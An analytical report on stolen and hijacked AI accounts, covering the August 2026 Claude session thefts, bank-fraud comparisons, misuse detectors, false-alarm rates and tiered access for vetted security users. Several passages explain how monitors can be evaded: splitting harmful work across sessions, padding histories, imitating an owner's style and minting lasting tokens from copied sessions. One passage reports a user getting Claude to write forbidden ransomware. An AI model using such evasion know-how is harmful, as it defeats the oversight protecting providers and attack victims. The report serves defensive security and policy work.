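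In practice, customers still bear many of the losses. The EBA and ECB found that customers bore 38 per cent of card losses in 2024 and about 85 per cent of losses from bank transfers. Banks in Ireland covered more than 80 per cent of card losses, whereas customers in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania often bore more than 70 per cent. The authorities suspect that customers' share of transfer losses is high partly because banks may treat strong authentication, which is meant to protect customers, as proof that the customer authorised the payment.

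Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into making payments within the UK, up to £85,000. In the first year, victims got back 88 per cent of the losses the rule covers. UK Finance says that reimbursement isn't stopping the fraud, and complains that banks have to pay while the online platforms where many scams begin do not. Its members would gain from sharing the cost, but the argument is reasonable, because making banks liable gives them a reason to stop suspicious payments without giving a social network a reason to remove a false advertisement.

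AI access has no comparable rules for dividing losses. OpenAI's terms for vetted customers hold them responsible for everything done with their credentials. This puts them in roughly the position of a European customer whose bank assumes that an authenticated payment is genuine. If the customer pays the bill for a stolen key, the provider loses nothing directly. Its reasons to invest in security are its reputation, customer trust and possible regulation, which are harder to put into a budget than a fraud loss.

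### What AI providers can borrow

Spending limits are the easiest payment safeguard to apply to AI accounts. If a customer caps an API key at $100 a day, a thief who uses it for three weeks can spend at most $2,100. The cap would hurt resellers, who need a lot of usage to make money. It would do less to stop an intruder who only needs the model's help with a few difficult steps.

Providers can also refuse a request without closing the account, as banks refuse a payment without cancelling the card. A mistaken refusal does less harm than a mistaken closure, so providers can refuse requests on weaker evidence.

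An extra check for unusual requests could copy the European rule that an approval is valid for one payment only. For example, before the model attacks a named system, the provider could require the customer to approve that particular task with a hardware key. A thief with only a copied session couldn't give that approval. Anthropic already requires somebody with authority to approve each test in advance, but that approval happens inside the customer's organisation, and the published conditions don't tie it to a particular request. Even with the hardware key check, a customer who believed a false client would still approve the task, and customers who got too many approval prompts would learn to approve them without reading.

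Banks also cancel cards before a thief has used them. In 2025, a unit at UK Finance passed almost 2.8 million compromised card numbers to the issuers. AI providers could also cancel the keys and session tokens that researchers find in stolen data. If a provider cancels a session, the owner only has to log in again. Cancelling an API key can stop a customer's product from working, so providers may hesitate unless the customer has a replacement ready.

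### Nobody disputes a harmful answer

Banks find out about much of their fraud from customers, who can see every payment on a statement and have money to lose. When a thief uses someone's AI subscription, the monthly fee stays the same, so the bill gives no sign of the theft. The owner of a stolen API key may notice a larger bill, but not what the thief asked for. Victims of an attack have reason to complain, but they rarely know that the attacker used an AI model, let alone whose account it was.

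This means a provider can't safely copy the way banks train their models. Suppose thieves hijack 100 accounts and ten of the owners notice and report it. If the provider assumed every unreported use was genuine, it would label the other 90 cases as honest customers, and its model would learn to treat the thieves' requests as normal. Waiting 120 days wouldn't help, because most of the missing reports would never come. The provider would need to find its own examples, for instance by having staff contact a random sample of customers, as in Deng's proposal. That would take time and mean looking into the accounts of people who had done nothing wrong.

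Banks can also undo some of the damage. British victims of authorised push payment fraud got back £354 million of the £576 million they lost in 2025, from their own bank or from the account that received the money. An AI provider can refund a stolen key's usage, but it can't take back a working exploit or remove people's political opinions from a criminal's search engine. Detection after the event, which is how banks catch most card fraud, is therefore less useful to an AI company, though it can still end a campaign that would otherwise last for weeks.

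The amount at risk is also much harder for an AI provider to estimate. A bank knows it can lose about €120 on a €120 payment, but an answer that costs a few cents to produce might be harmless or might help somebody break into a hospital. Suppose that answering a certain kind of request for a thief would cause $1 million of harm on average, and that wrongly refusing an honest customer costs $5. By the bank's formula, the provider should refuse whenever the chance that the user is a thief is above about five in a million. It would then turn away a customer who was 99.999 per cent certain to be genuine. No check of identity or behaviour is likely to be that accurate, so the provider has to decide whether the model should answer requests this dangerous for anybody.

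## Can a model provider tell from use that an account has changed hands?

An AI provider receives the full text of every request, so it ought to be better placed to notice a stranger using an account than a bank, which has to judge a card payment from a few facts such as the amount, the shop and the time. In August 2026, Anthropic noticed thieves using its customers' Claude accounts and signed them out. However, those thieves seem to have used the accounts heavily and made little effort to hide. A thief who asks a few well-chosen questions on a security professional's account would be much harder to spot.

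Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists six kinds of information that could help a company detect misuse: the user's prompt, the model's first response, the rest of the conversation, the user's past conversations, other users' conversations, and background information about the user. A company may want to leave some out because using them costs money, invades privacy or inconveniences customers. Identity checks supply the background information. The other five can reveal a takeover in three ways, though each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

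| Evidence | What a takeover might change | Honest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asks for | Requests for attacks on an account that never made any | A new job, or an authorised test |
| How use differs from the account's past | Volume, hours, network, tools or writing style | A deadline, a trip, a new project or an agent that runs overnight |
| Links between accounts | Unrelated accounts start using one address or working on parts of one task | A shared VPN, an office network or popular software |

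### The hijacked Claude sessions of August 2026

In the last week of August, Anthropic emailed some Claude customers to explain why it had signed them out and deleted their saved payment cards. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026) quotes the email, in which Anthropic wrote that a "bad actor" was using common infostealer malware to copy login sessions and use up the customers' allowances. Anthropic had found six families of malware, five on Windows and one on a small number of Macs.

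The infostealer infections may have been old. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the thief had "now started picking the Claude sessions out of what it collected".

Paid Claude plans include a usage allowance. Customers who use it up can continue on prepaid credits if they have turned that option on, and they can also turn on automatic purchases for when the balance runs low. Malwarebytes notes that a thief could use up the allowance, then the credits, and then trigger more purchases on the owner's card. Anthropic told customers that if their limits had seemed to refill and then drain while they weren't using Claude, the thief was the likely cause.

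Anthropic ended the stolen sessions and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. Deleting the saved card limited the damage if the malware also copied the next session. Customers kept their plans until the end of the billing period. Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* that Anthropic also warned them it might sign them out again if it saw more signs of misuse.

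In at least one case, the customer seems to have noticed before Anthropic did. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, describes Grant De Swardt, an independent AI consultant in Britain. His usage rose from 45 to 55 per cent of his limit after he had stopped the Claude services he was running. He investigated and contacted Anthropic, which told him that somebody had used a stolen session key to create access tokens for Claude Code, its programming tool. De Swardt disputes that anyone compromised him. He got back £44.49, or about $60, of his $200 subscription.

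When a customer connects Claude Code to an account, Anthropic issues a token that works as a second credential, so the tool doesn't need a new login each time. A thief with a copied session looks like the signed-in owner, so the thief can presumably approve a connection for a copy of Claude Code on another computer. Anthropic would then issue a token directly to the thief, and the malware would not need to steal one.

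Ending the original session may not cancel the token. In April, a blogger writing as cyborghound said that signing out of all sessions on a hijacked Claude account had left existing tokens working. The blogger cites an entry in Anthropic's public issue tracker, where a user found tokens still valid after three or four days. This is weak evidence from one victim, and Anthropic may have fixed the problem before August. The passages of the August email that news outlets quoted mention the stolen sessions but not any tokens created from them.

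The same trick could weaken device binding. A copied cookie works for only a few minutes, but that may be long enough for a thief to create a token that lasts much longer. A provider could prevent this by asking for a passkey before it connects a new tool to the account.

Anthropic did not tell customers what its systems had detected. The published parts of the email also leave out how many accounts the thief used, how long the thief controlled each session and what the thief asked Claude to do. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* reports that Anthropic did not reply to its questions. Some secrecy is reasonable, since resellers study Anthropic's software to learn when its detection changes. But without these details, outsiders can't tell how many hijacked accounts Anthropic missed, or how many honest customers it told to look for malware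 they didn't have.

The thief's heavy use probably helped Anthropic notice the theft. One customer claimed on Reddit to have reached 49 per cent of the limit in about 12 minutes while barely using the service. Anthropic also had a financial reason to look, because it pays for the computing when a thief uses up a subscriber's allowance, as Engadget notes. When an API key is stolen, the customer pays. According to Okta, stolen AI access recently left one organisation with a bill of nearly $1 million, so even very large thefts can continue for some time when the provider isn't paying.

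### Looking at what the user asks for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft disclose more about their content checks than about other kinds of monitoring. These checks are meant to detect harmful use by anyone, so they catch a thief only if the thief asks for something harmful, and they can't show whether the person asking is the owner.

Research on monitoring AI use for misuse is advancing quickly. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps on a single task, so having a second language model check every step is slow and expensive. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, instead use a much smaller classifier that reads the activations of the agent's model, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained the classifier on more than a million pieces of agents' work, some from automated attempts to make a model misbehave,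 with labels marking harmful requests and harmful help.

When set to flag no more than 5 per cent of harmless transcripts, the classifier caught 93.1 per cent of harmful pieces, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7 per cent. Running the classifier on one extra chip slowed the model's answers by 0.6 per cent with 64 people using the model at once. A provider could therefore check every step as it happens and stop an attack partway through.

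A patient thief can still avoid this kind of check by splitting up the work. *Magnet* (2026) tests attacks in which a user asks for harmless-looking pieces in separate sessions and combines them later. Checks on single sessions fail because no single session reveals the harmful goal. *Magnet* recommends tracking what a user has built with the model's help over time, instead of judging the user's intentions in each conversation.

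It also finds that a monitor that compresses a user's history into one simple summary can lose the important part if the attacker adds enough irrelevant material. On a hijacked account, the thief may not need to add any, because the owner is still using the account and the owner's ordinary requests make the thief's a smaller share of the total.

### Comparing customers with their own past

Comparing an account's use with its owner's habits might catch a thief whose requests are all harmless. Banks do this with card payments, where spending follows fairly stable patterns. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that AI use is less regular. An online purchase has a set structure and a clear goal, whereas a conversation with a model can be short or very long, and programs may repeatedly feed a model's answers back to it.

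Agents weaken two other signals, time of activity and technical skill. An agent can work while its owner sleeps, so activity at 4 a.m. no longer suggests that somebody in another time zone has the account. Anthropic reports that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an attack, because AI lets one person do work that used to need a skilled team. An account that suddenly starts producing expert code may still be used by the same beginner, now with a better model.

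Writing style might be harder for a thief to copy. Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, collected 20 English prompts from each of 1,034 ChatGPT users in a public dataset. The median prompt was only 98 characters long. The team trained several systems on most of each user's prompts and tested whether they could identify the author of the rest. The best system was right 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

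The systems did much worse when they had to decide whether a prompt came from a known user or a stranger. When set to make both kinds of error at the same rate, the best system rejected 38 per cent of known users' prompts and accepted 38 per cent of strangers' prompts. When the systems were strict enough to accept only 1 per cent of strangers' prompts, none recognised more than about 20 per cent of known users' prompts. One reason is that people's style changes with the subject. People tend to write shorter, more commanding sentences when they ask for code than when they ask a factual question.

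For account takeover, these error rates may be too pessimistic. Patel and colleagues compared each stranger with more than 800 known users and kept the closest match, while a thief has to resemble one particular owner. A provider can also combine many prompts. If verdicts on single prompts were independent and right 62 per cent of the time, a majority vote over 100 prompts would be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time. But the verdicts wouldn't be independent, since an owner who starts a new project will write unusual prompts for days. The thief would also have finished 100 requests before the provider decided.

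Other features of the data probably made the systems look better than they are. The dataset identifies users by their internet addresses, and the filters Patel and colleagues describe don't remove repeated prompts. A user who sends the same template 20 times is easy to recognise, and so is an automated program.

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could recognise known customers who started sending anonymous requests. They used a larger version of the same dataset and removed most repeated prompts. The provider in their study turned each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, then looked for the most similar older conversation. They set the system so that it wrongly matched 10 per cent of unknown users to a customer.

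| Type of user | Known users in the test | Share recognised in at least one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | About 500 to 1,500 | Up to 10% |
| Coding with an AI agent | About 30 | 50% to 75% |

The result for programmers is more relevant to security work, which also involves long sessions with code. Pham and colleagues had removed file paths, web links and project names from the coding conversations, all of which a real provider would have. But 30 people is a small sample, and they counted a user as recognised if the system matched a single conversation, whereas a takeover alarm has to recognise the owner nearly every time. The system recognised no conversations from between a quarter and a half of the programmers, so an alarm based on it would have flagged all their work as a stranger's.

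The two studies also differ on the effect of rewriting. Patel and colleagues found that having another model rephrase the prompts cut the share of authors correctly named from 64 to 43 per cent. Pham and colleagues found that it made almost no difference, probably because their system relied on subject matter, which rewriting preserves, while Patel's best systems relied heavily on word choice. A thief could therefore get around a style check by asking a model to imitate the owner, perhaps using the owner's saved chats as examples. A check on subject matter is harder to evade, but it will also flag honest customers who change projects.

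### How many alarms would be false

Even with a good detector, it is hard to identify stolen accounts when thieves control very few at a time. Suppose thieves take over 1 per cent of a provider's 10,000 vetted accounts each year and use each one for five days. That makes 100 takeovers and 500 days of use, so thieves control about 1.4 accounts (500 ÷ 365) on an average day.

Suppose a detector checks each account once a day, flagging 90 per cent of stolen accounts and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. Each day it will flag about 1.2 stolen accounts and 100 legitimate ones, or roughly 80 legitimate accounts for every stolen one.

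| Honest accounts flagged per day | Honest customers flagged | Thieves flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.2 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 1.2 | 92% |

If the detector caught every thief instead of 90 per cent of them, it would flag only about one more a week. But cutting false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would spare 90 honest customers a day from being flagged.

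The table also counts each thief once for every day of the takeover. If the provider locks the account at the first flag, it has only 100 thieves to catch in a year. At a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, it would also flag about 365 honest customers in that year, so only about one flag in five would identify a thief.

Nobody has published the real rate of takeovers for AI accounts. The made-up rate in this example is about 27 takeovers a day per million accounts, three times the rate Google saw for manual hijackings in the early 2010s. If the real rate is lower, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

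The published detectors have false-alarm rates far above 0.01 per cent. If each of the 10,000 customers ran ten harmless agent sessions a day, the classifier from Alfano and colleagues could flag up to 5,000 of those sessions daily at the setting they report. A provider might choose a stricter setting or use the classifier to decide which sessions a slower model should read, but either change would probably lower the 93 per cent detection rate.

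The number of false alarms a provider can tolerate depends on what it does after a flag. If a flag only makes the customer touch a passkey, a 1 per cent daily false-alarm rate would interrupt an honest customer about once every 100 days. That is much less often than the fresh login every 30 days that NIST recommends even at its lowest level, and the passkey check would stop most thieves who have only a copied session. Asking customers to delete their cards and scan their computers burdens them far more. If staff spent 20 minutes investigating each of 100 flags a day, they would need about 33 hours a day, most of it spent reading honest people's conversations.

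A provider that suspects an API key has been stolen can't ask for a passkey check, because nobody is there to respond. It has to contact the owner, limit the key's request rate or cancel the key. These steps require much stronger evidence than a passkey check would, even though the owner is less likely to be watching.

### Looking across accounts

A sign too weak to act on in one account can become strong when it appears in several at once. Suppose 20 unrelated customers start sending requests from the same new address, and the detector with a 1 per cent false alarm rate flags five of them that day. If false alarms were independent, the chance of five or more would be about one in 730,000. In practice, false alarms in honest accounts can share a cause, such as a new version of a popular coding tool or a VPN that many customers use, so a provider would first have to rule out such causes.

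Anthropic blamed the August hijackings on a single "bad actor", which suggests it saw something linking the accounts, though it didn't say what. Its reports on account pools and on GTG-50029, the hacktivist who mixed their use of stolen keys with the owners' traffic, also depend on linking activity across customers. After it found a Chinese-speaking espionage group, it banned the group's accounts and added monitoring for related activity.

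Companies use such links after they have found a thief. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) proposes a monitor that looks for them while an attack is happening. In the attacks the paper studies, several accounts each do one harmless-looking part of a harmful task, so a monitor that reads one conversation at a time misses the attack. The proposed monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts. Regrouping all the traffic after every action would take too long, so it keeps a compact summary of each group and matches new conversations to those summaries.

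In real time, the monitor found attacks hidden among many harmless coding sessions. But the traffic was simulated, and attacks are easier to spot among the sessions of ordinary programmers than among those of security professionals. At a testing firm with 75 approved users, many people would run similar scans against different clients on the same day, which would look very much like a group of accounts dividing up an attack.

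Privacy services could also cause false alarms. Pham and colleagues describe companies that forward people's requests to AI providers without their names or internet addresses. The provider sees requests from many unrelated people through one account, as it would if someone were reselling stolen access. Customers who pay for such a service to hide their identity from AI companies may therefore trigger checks for stolen accounts.

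Links between accounts help least against a thief who wants one particular account. If a criminal buys a single researcher's session and uses it for two days, the provider has no other accounts to link it to.

### Why vetted accounts are the hard case

Suppose a thief asks for a working exploit on half the days they use an account, an ordinary customer on one day in 1,000, and a professional penetration tester on four days in ten. Before any request, the chance that a thief holds a given account is about 0.014 per cent, as in the example above. On an ordinary account, the request is 500 times as likely from a thief as from the owner, and the chance rises to about 6 per cent. On the tester's account, it is only 1.25 times as likely, and the chance rises to about 0.017 per cent, so the provider learns almost nothing from the request.

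A tester's past use is little help either, because testers change clients every few weeks, and each client brings new systems, tools and perhaps a different network. Some tests run at night to avoid disrupting the client's business. Over a few months, an honest tester could produce nearly every change in the first table without anybody stealing the account.

Anthropic relaxes some content checks for approved security professionals, but it still forbids some activity at every tier of its programme for them, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request that states a malicious purpose. A provider can look for this activity because approved work should never include it. However, a careful thief will not mention extortion, and can write the ransom note with another company's model.

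Behaviour after a successful break-in may be more revealing. Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliates typically went straight to the victim's databases to look for customer records. An authorised tester usually needs only to prove that the records can be reached, often by copying a few. Bulk copying from a live database would therefore be suspicious even on an account with permission to attack systems. Google's researchers hoped to recognise email thieves in a similar way. But the provider sees the copying only after the break-in has succeeded, and a thief who wants only an exploit may do the rest elsewhere.

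The volume of use seems to have given the August thieves away, but it may not help much in detecting someone who bought a vetted account for its permissions. A reseller wants as much use as possible, while that buyer may need only an afternoon. On Anthropic's Pro plan, customers have to buy extra credits to use Mythos models, so an unexpected purchase could alert the owner. The Max plan includes Mythos for up to half of the weekly limit, so a thief could use a little of it without buying anything.

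### What a provider has to keep

All of these comparisons require the provider to keep some record of a customer's past use, whereas a classifier can check a request as it arrives without storing it. Anthropic requires data retention in its programme for vetted security professionals so that it can monitor for cyber misuse. By default, it also requires that people be able to review the conversations its automated systems flag.

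The second requirement keeps most customers of Amazon's AI service, Bedrock, out of the programme because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flagged conversations. Customers on Google's cloud have to switch on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location.

An organisation that Anthropic has already excused from data retention on its Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the programme with zero data retention for its own internal work. For now, only these organisations can join through Bedrock, because it lacks the human review that other customers normally have to accept. Anthropic presumably has other reasons to trust the exempt organisations, but those reasons don't apply to a thief using an employee's login. Anthropic could still check the thief's requests as they arrived, but it would have no stored conversations to review afterwards.

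Anthropic plans a compromise, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations will store the data in cloud systems they control. This would preserve the evidence without leaving it on Anthropic's servers. It would work less well if the thief had also broken into the customer's cloud, because a thief with enough control there could delete the records.

Customers have good reasons to want an exemption. A penetration tester's conversations may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed, along with internal network maps and passwords found during the test. Someone who stole the provider's copies could use them to break into many companies. The provider may also have to hand over the records in court. Pham and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying of users' most sensitive chats that in a lawsuit "we could be required to produce that."

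Keeping less detailed records reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A provider could delete the text and keep only the lists of numbers that represent each conversation's meaning, but Pham and colleagues recognised people from such lists. Patel and colleagues call recognising users from their prompts a new means of surveillance, because it works without the users knowing. A company that could reliably tell an owner from a thief could also recognise the same person on an account opened under another name.

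Keeping records for only a short time makes honest customers look more unusual. Telenor's login system needed at least six months of records to avoid constantly questioning people, and work with an AI model varies much more than the device and place somebody logs in from. If a provider deleted everything after 30 days, a tester who changed clients every six weeks would regularly have no earlier client on record, so the work for each new client would look like a new user's.

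## How much should a verified identity unlock?

A provider may never notice a careful thief using a vetted account, so it has to assume that some users of its least restricted models are not the people it approved. It can still make sense to give verified users more access than strangers. How much more depends on how much the extra access helps honest customers and how much harm an occasional impostor could do with it.

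### Why it matters who is asking

A vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Someone trying to help a virus escape the immune system might ask the same thing after splitting the problem into harmless-looking questions. Wybitul (2025) uses this example in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* to argue that a safety system can't judge such requests from the text alone, because the harm depends on who is asking and why. An attacker can make up an explanation in the chat more easily than they can fake an identity document or a biosafety certificate.

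Wybitul proposes that providers sort sensitive knowledge into categories and require a different check for each. In biology, for example, basic knowledge would be open to everyone, gene-editing protocols would require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. An attacker who split up a harmful question would then need credentials for the parts.

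Wybitul argues that honest users lose nothing if a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, since they can ignore the offer and accept the refusal. This argument is weakened by the fact that the provider also decides what it would otherwise refuse. A company that blocks most security work on its general models and then offers verified users a way around the block has made some honest people worse off than before. Asking for verification where the model now answers freely does burden honest users, but Wybitul estimates, based on data from Anthropic, that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of requests.

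OpenAI and Anthropic make similar arguments about security work. When OpenAI started its programme, it said that restrictions meant to prevent harm had got in the way of good-faith work. By April, it was arguing that risk depends on the user and the evidence that they can be trusted, as well as on the model, and that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" and says that defenders need the most powerful tools too.

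Anthropic now thinks trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities. It found people using its models to study new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons, and concluded that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" when the user's intent is unclear.

The general idea predates these programmes. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers keep a model on their own servers and let people use it under rules. Anyone who has a copy of a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can offer different tiers of access, limit requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. But anyone who steals a user's account gets that user's access.

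*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that access rules should help defenders as well as keep attackers out. If developers deny a capability to everyone, attackers may still get something similar by using open models, stealing a restricted model or building their own, while defenders go without. The institute calls this an "offensive overhang". It recommends spreading weaker capabilities widely, managing access to stronger ones, and limiting the most dangerous to a few selected users.

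For the middle ground, where access is managed, the institute outlines three tiers. Major software and security companies would get a model with minimal safeguards. Smaller trusted firms and researchers could use a model to demonstrate a software flaw, but not to plan a detailed attack on a particular target. Everyone else would keep the standard safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built similar systems.

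### How much of the misuse would come from thieves?

The institute also warned that defenders with special access would become valuable targets. In its sketch, large companies get the widest access, partly because they are better at preventing credential theft, but the institute noted that hostile governments have more reason to attack these companies.

How serious this is depends on how many harmful users are thieves and how many are vetted members. Nobody has published either number, so the figures here are invented. If thieves steal 1 per cent of vetted accounts a year and keep each for five days, they hold about one account in 7,300 at any moment, or ten in a programme with 73,000 accounts. Suppose half of the thieves intend harm, and one genuine member in 10,000 does. There would then be five harmful thieves and about seven harmful members, so thieves would be about 41 per cent of those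 intending harm. If only 5 per cent of thieves intend harm, because most want free usage or something to resell, their share falls to about 6 per cent.

The result also depends on how long a thief keeps the account:

| Time a thief keeps an account | Thieves' share if half intend harm | Thieves' share if 5% intend harm |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 12% | 1% |
| Five days | 41% | 6% |
| Three weeks | 74% | 22% |

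One group used a stolen Claude key for about three weeks. The right-hand column probably fits thieves who find a vetted account by chance in a batch of stolen data. The middle column is closer to what would happen if criminals sought out vetted accounts for their permissions, which would probably also raise the takeover rate.

The table counts the people with access at one moment. Counting everyone who has access during a year gives a very different answer. Among 10,000 accounts there would be 100 thieves, 50 of them intending harm, and still only one member intending harm. Thieves would make up 98 per cent of those intending harm, or 83 per cent if only 5 per cent of thieves intended harm.

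Which count is more useful depends on how long the harm takes. A dishonest member can use the model all year, so the first count suits a campaign that needs months of help. The second count is better if an attacker needs the model for only an afternoon to write one exploit, and in that case the risk from theft is much greater than the table suggests.

These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how much to unlock. When half of the thieves intend harm, about one account in 5,900 is in harmful hands at any moment, compared with one in 10,000 without theft. Suppose wider access is worth $100 to each honest customer. Granting it then does more good than harm as long as each harmful user would cause less than about $590,000 of extra damage. Without theft, that limit would be about $1 million. By this measure, theft is a reason for more caution but not for abandoning the programme.

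If a capability could cause a billion dollars in damage, even one harmful account in 10,000 would be far too many, so the provider should refuse requests for it from everyone.

### When an attacker can use another model

That calculation includes only damage the attacker couldn't have done with a different model. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them with no identity check and no provider to watch the user or close an account. *Asymmetry by Design* describes such models as "just behind the frontier". OpenAI predicted in February that several providers would soon offer models with strong security skills, including open-weight ones.

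*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the risks in biology, lists inconsistent customer checks and leakage through open-weight models as the current gaps at cloud and computing companies. Opponents of identity checks could argue that these burden honest customers while attackers download an open-weight model instead.

This is a good argument against restricting anything an open model already does well, and the institute suggests that developers promote access in that case. An open alternative also makes a stolen account less valuable, since few people would pay for a stolen login to get what they could download. But the argument doesn't apply to abilities that only the restricted models have. Providers therefore need to keep reviewing which abilities those are, and drop restrictions that no longer stop anyone.

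An attacker can also switch to a model that seems less protected, as Zhipu did after it gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills. Anthropic says Zhipu's researchers used public data on software flaws to write security puzzles, had another American company's top model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

Anthropic doesn't report that Zhipu tried to get a vetted account instead. This is a single case, described by the company whose safeguards it reflects well on. Both replacements were commercial models, so Zhipu didn't need open weights to carry on. Anthropic's strict rules protected Fable but couldn't stop Zhipu from getting similar help from models with weaker rules, including one of Anthropic's own.

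### What honest users give up

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. Wybitul acknowledges that linking people's real identities to their requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks.

*Asymmetry by Design* suggests several ways to monitor accounts with less loss of privacy. Records of login attempts, key use and session patterns can reveal unauthorised access without exposing what the customer was working on. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer analyse data without decrypting it, might allow some checks on the content as well. But login records reveal little about a thief who works through the owner's own computer. The paper also points out that AI companies have a commercial reason to monitor less than their rivals, because some customers will choose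 the provider that respects their privacy most.

Identity checks exclude some honest people altogether. OpenAI limits access by age and region, and Wybitul notes that some professional certificates don't exist in every country. The institute worries about schools, water utilities and hospitals, which criminals often attack and which may not be able to afford even basic security tools. It recommends giving priority to software suppliers and security firms whose work protects many others. Wybitul suggests manual approval for people who can't get the usual certificate, though an impostor can more easily persuade a reviewer who accepts unusual evidence.

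Practitioners also complain that they can't tell what the checks are looking for. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes using Claude Code in September and seeing a message that Opus 5.5's safeguards had flagged the session as related to security. The session then switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. Van de Meer explains that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including saved memories, search results and files, so the cause may be something the user never saw.

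Helton (2026) describes a similar experience in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, after asking in April about new settings in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. Anthropic approved Helton for wider access within days, but Helton thought the check "wasn't exactly robust". Applicants to OpenAI's programme who fail verification get little explanation, because OpenAI doesn't let its support staff give details of the checks.

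Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed explanation would help people who use forged documents. But a provider could explain why it blocked a request without revealing how it detects fraud. Under Wybitul's proposal, the provider would tell a refused user which verification they need for that topic.

Finally, these programmes give a few companies the power to decide who can use the strongest tools. Shevlane accepts this is a problem but doubts that giving everyone a copy of the model would solve it. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say over how others use it. Wider availability may not help the least powerful either. Police, for example, benefit most from handcuffs because the law lets them make arrests. Shevlane would prefer governments or independent bodies to set the standards for access.

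The institute also suggests that an outside organisation could accredit security experts, especially when the applicant competes with the AI company. For now, the companies mostly make these decisions themselves. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and only its highest tier involves the US government.

### Limiting what one approval unlocks

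Blocking some activities in every tier can reduce the damage a thief could do. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference for all its approved customers. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, similarly recommends that developers remove the most dangerous material from the training data and have models refuse questions about it from almost everyone. It would open a second category to verified scientists whose institutions supervise them, but lists credential sharing, impersonation and the difficulty of verifying intent as unsolved problems for that category.

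A prohibition protects against thieves only if the model enforces it. When Anthropic approved Helton in April, it said the approval didn't cover writing ransomware, but Helton then got Claude Opus 4.7 to write some. Helton tested the older, single-tier programme, so this doesn't show how well the current blocks work. A provider could test its blocks by having staff try the forbidden requests from an approved account in each tier.

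Another approach is to keep the standard safeguards on the most capable model even for verified users, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra for members of Daybreak Blue. Someone who steals a Blue account then can't use the strongest model under the looser rules. But OpenAI says it is working to extend those rules to Astra for Blue members, so this protection may be temporary.

Limiting the number of users at each approved organisation reduces the chance that one of their accounts is stolen. If thieves take over 1 per cent of accounts a year, independently of one another, an organisation with 25 approved users has a 22 per cent chance of at least one takeover in a year. With 75 users the chance is 53 per cent, and with 500 it is above 99 per cent. At that rate, Anthropic's caps of 25 and 75 users for its two higher tiers leave a substantial risk, but a much smaller one than if a large company could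 give the access to its whole staff.

Both companies also keep the wider permissions separate from everyday work. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in an organisation's default API project, and Anthropic doesn't allow its equivalent in the default workspace. Anthropic advises customers with several tiers to keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account, and to give no special access to employees who don't do security work. With this separation, a key stolen from a customer's customer-service software would carry only ordinary permissions.

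Even in an approved project, a program using OpenAI's API has to request Daybreak explicitly, and some models apply the standard safeguards if it doesn't. In Codex, the user turns on a switch. A thief can do the same, so this step alone does little to stop one, but it would be a natural place to ask for another touch of a hardware key. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes that security researchers prove their identity each time they use the advanced features, and that the riskiest models be available only from secured terminals in controlled buildings. OpenAI's address restrictions for GPT-6 Cyber are a milder version of this.

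Permissions could also expire. The institute suggests granting some access only until a particular job is finished. A tester who carries out four two-week tests a year needs wider permissions for 56 days, so a thief who got in on a random day would have about an 85 per cent chance of finding them switched off. The tester would have to request them again for each job, and the provider or employer would have to approve each request quickly enough not to delay the work.

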